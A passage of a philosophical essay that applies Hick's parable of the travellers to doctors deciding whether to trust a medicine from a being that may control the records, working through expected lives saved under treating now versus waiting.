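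Hick says the travellers can't use what they will see at the end as evidence on the way. Likewise, the doctors can't justify more trust today on the grounds that the truth about the medicine will emerge in five years. But Hick adds that the two beliefs make different plans appropriate now. Unlike his travellers, who have only one road, the doctors can choose how many people to treat and when.

Suppose 10,000 people have cancer and the doctors think the medicine is 66% likely to be good. A good medicine saves everyone who takes it, and a bad one does harm equivalent to one death for each person who takes it. If the doctors treat everybody now, the average result is equivalent to saving 3,200 lives. Or they can treat 100 people and wait five years for any hidden harm to show, though 2,000 of the others will die in the meantime. If the records are genuine, the doctors will then treat the remaining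 7,900 only if the medicine is good, which raises the average to about 5,250. But if the being still controls the records, the results will look clean even if the medicine is bad, so the doctors will treat the 7,900 either way and the average will be only 2,560.

On these figures, waiting is better if there is more than about a 24% chance that the records will be genuine. The most useful thing the doctors can do today may therefore be to find a place to keep records where the being can't reach them. If the being instead promises a happy life after death, the doctors gain nothing by waiting and must decide based on how much they already trust it.
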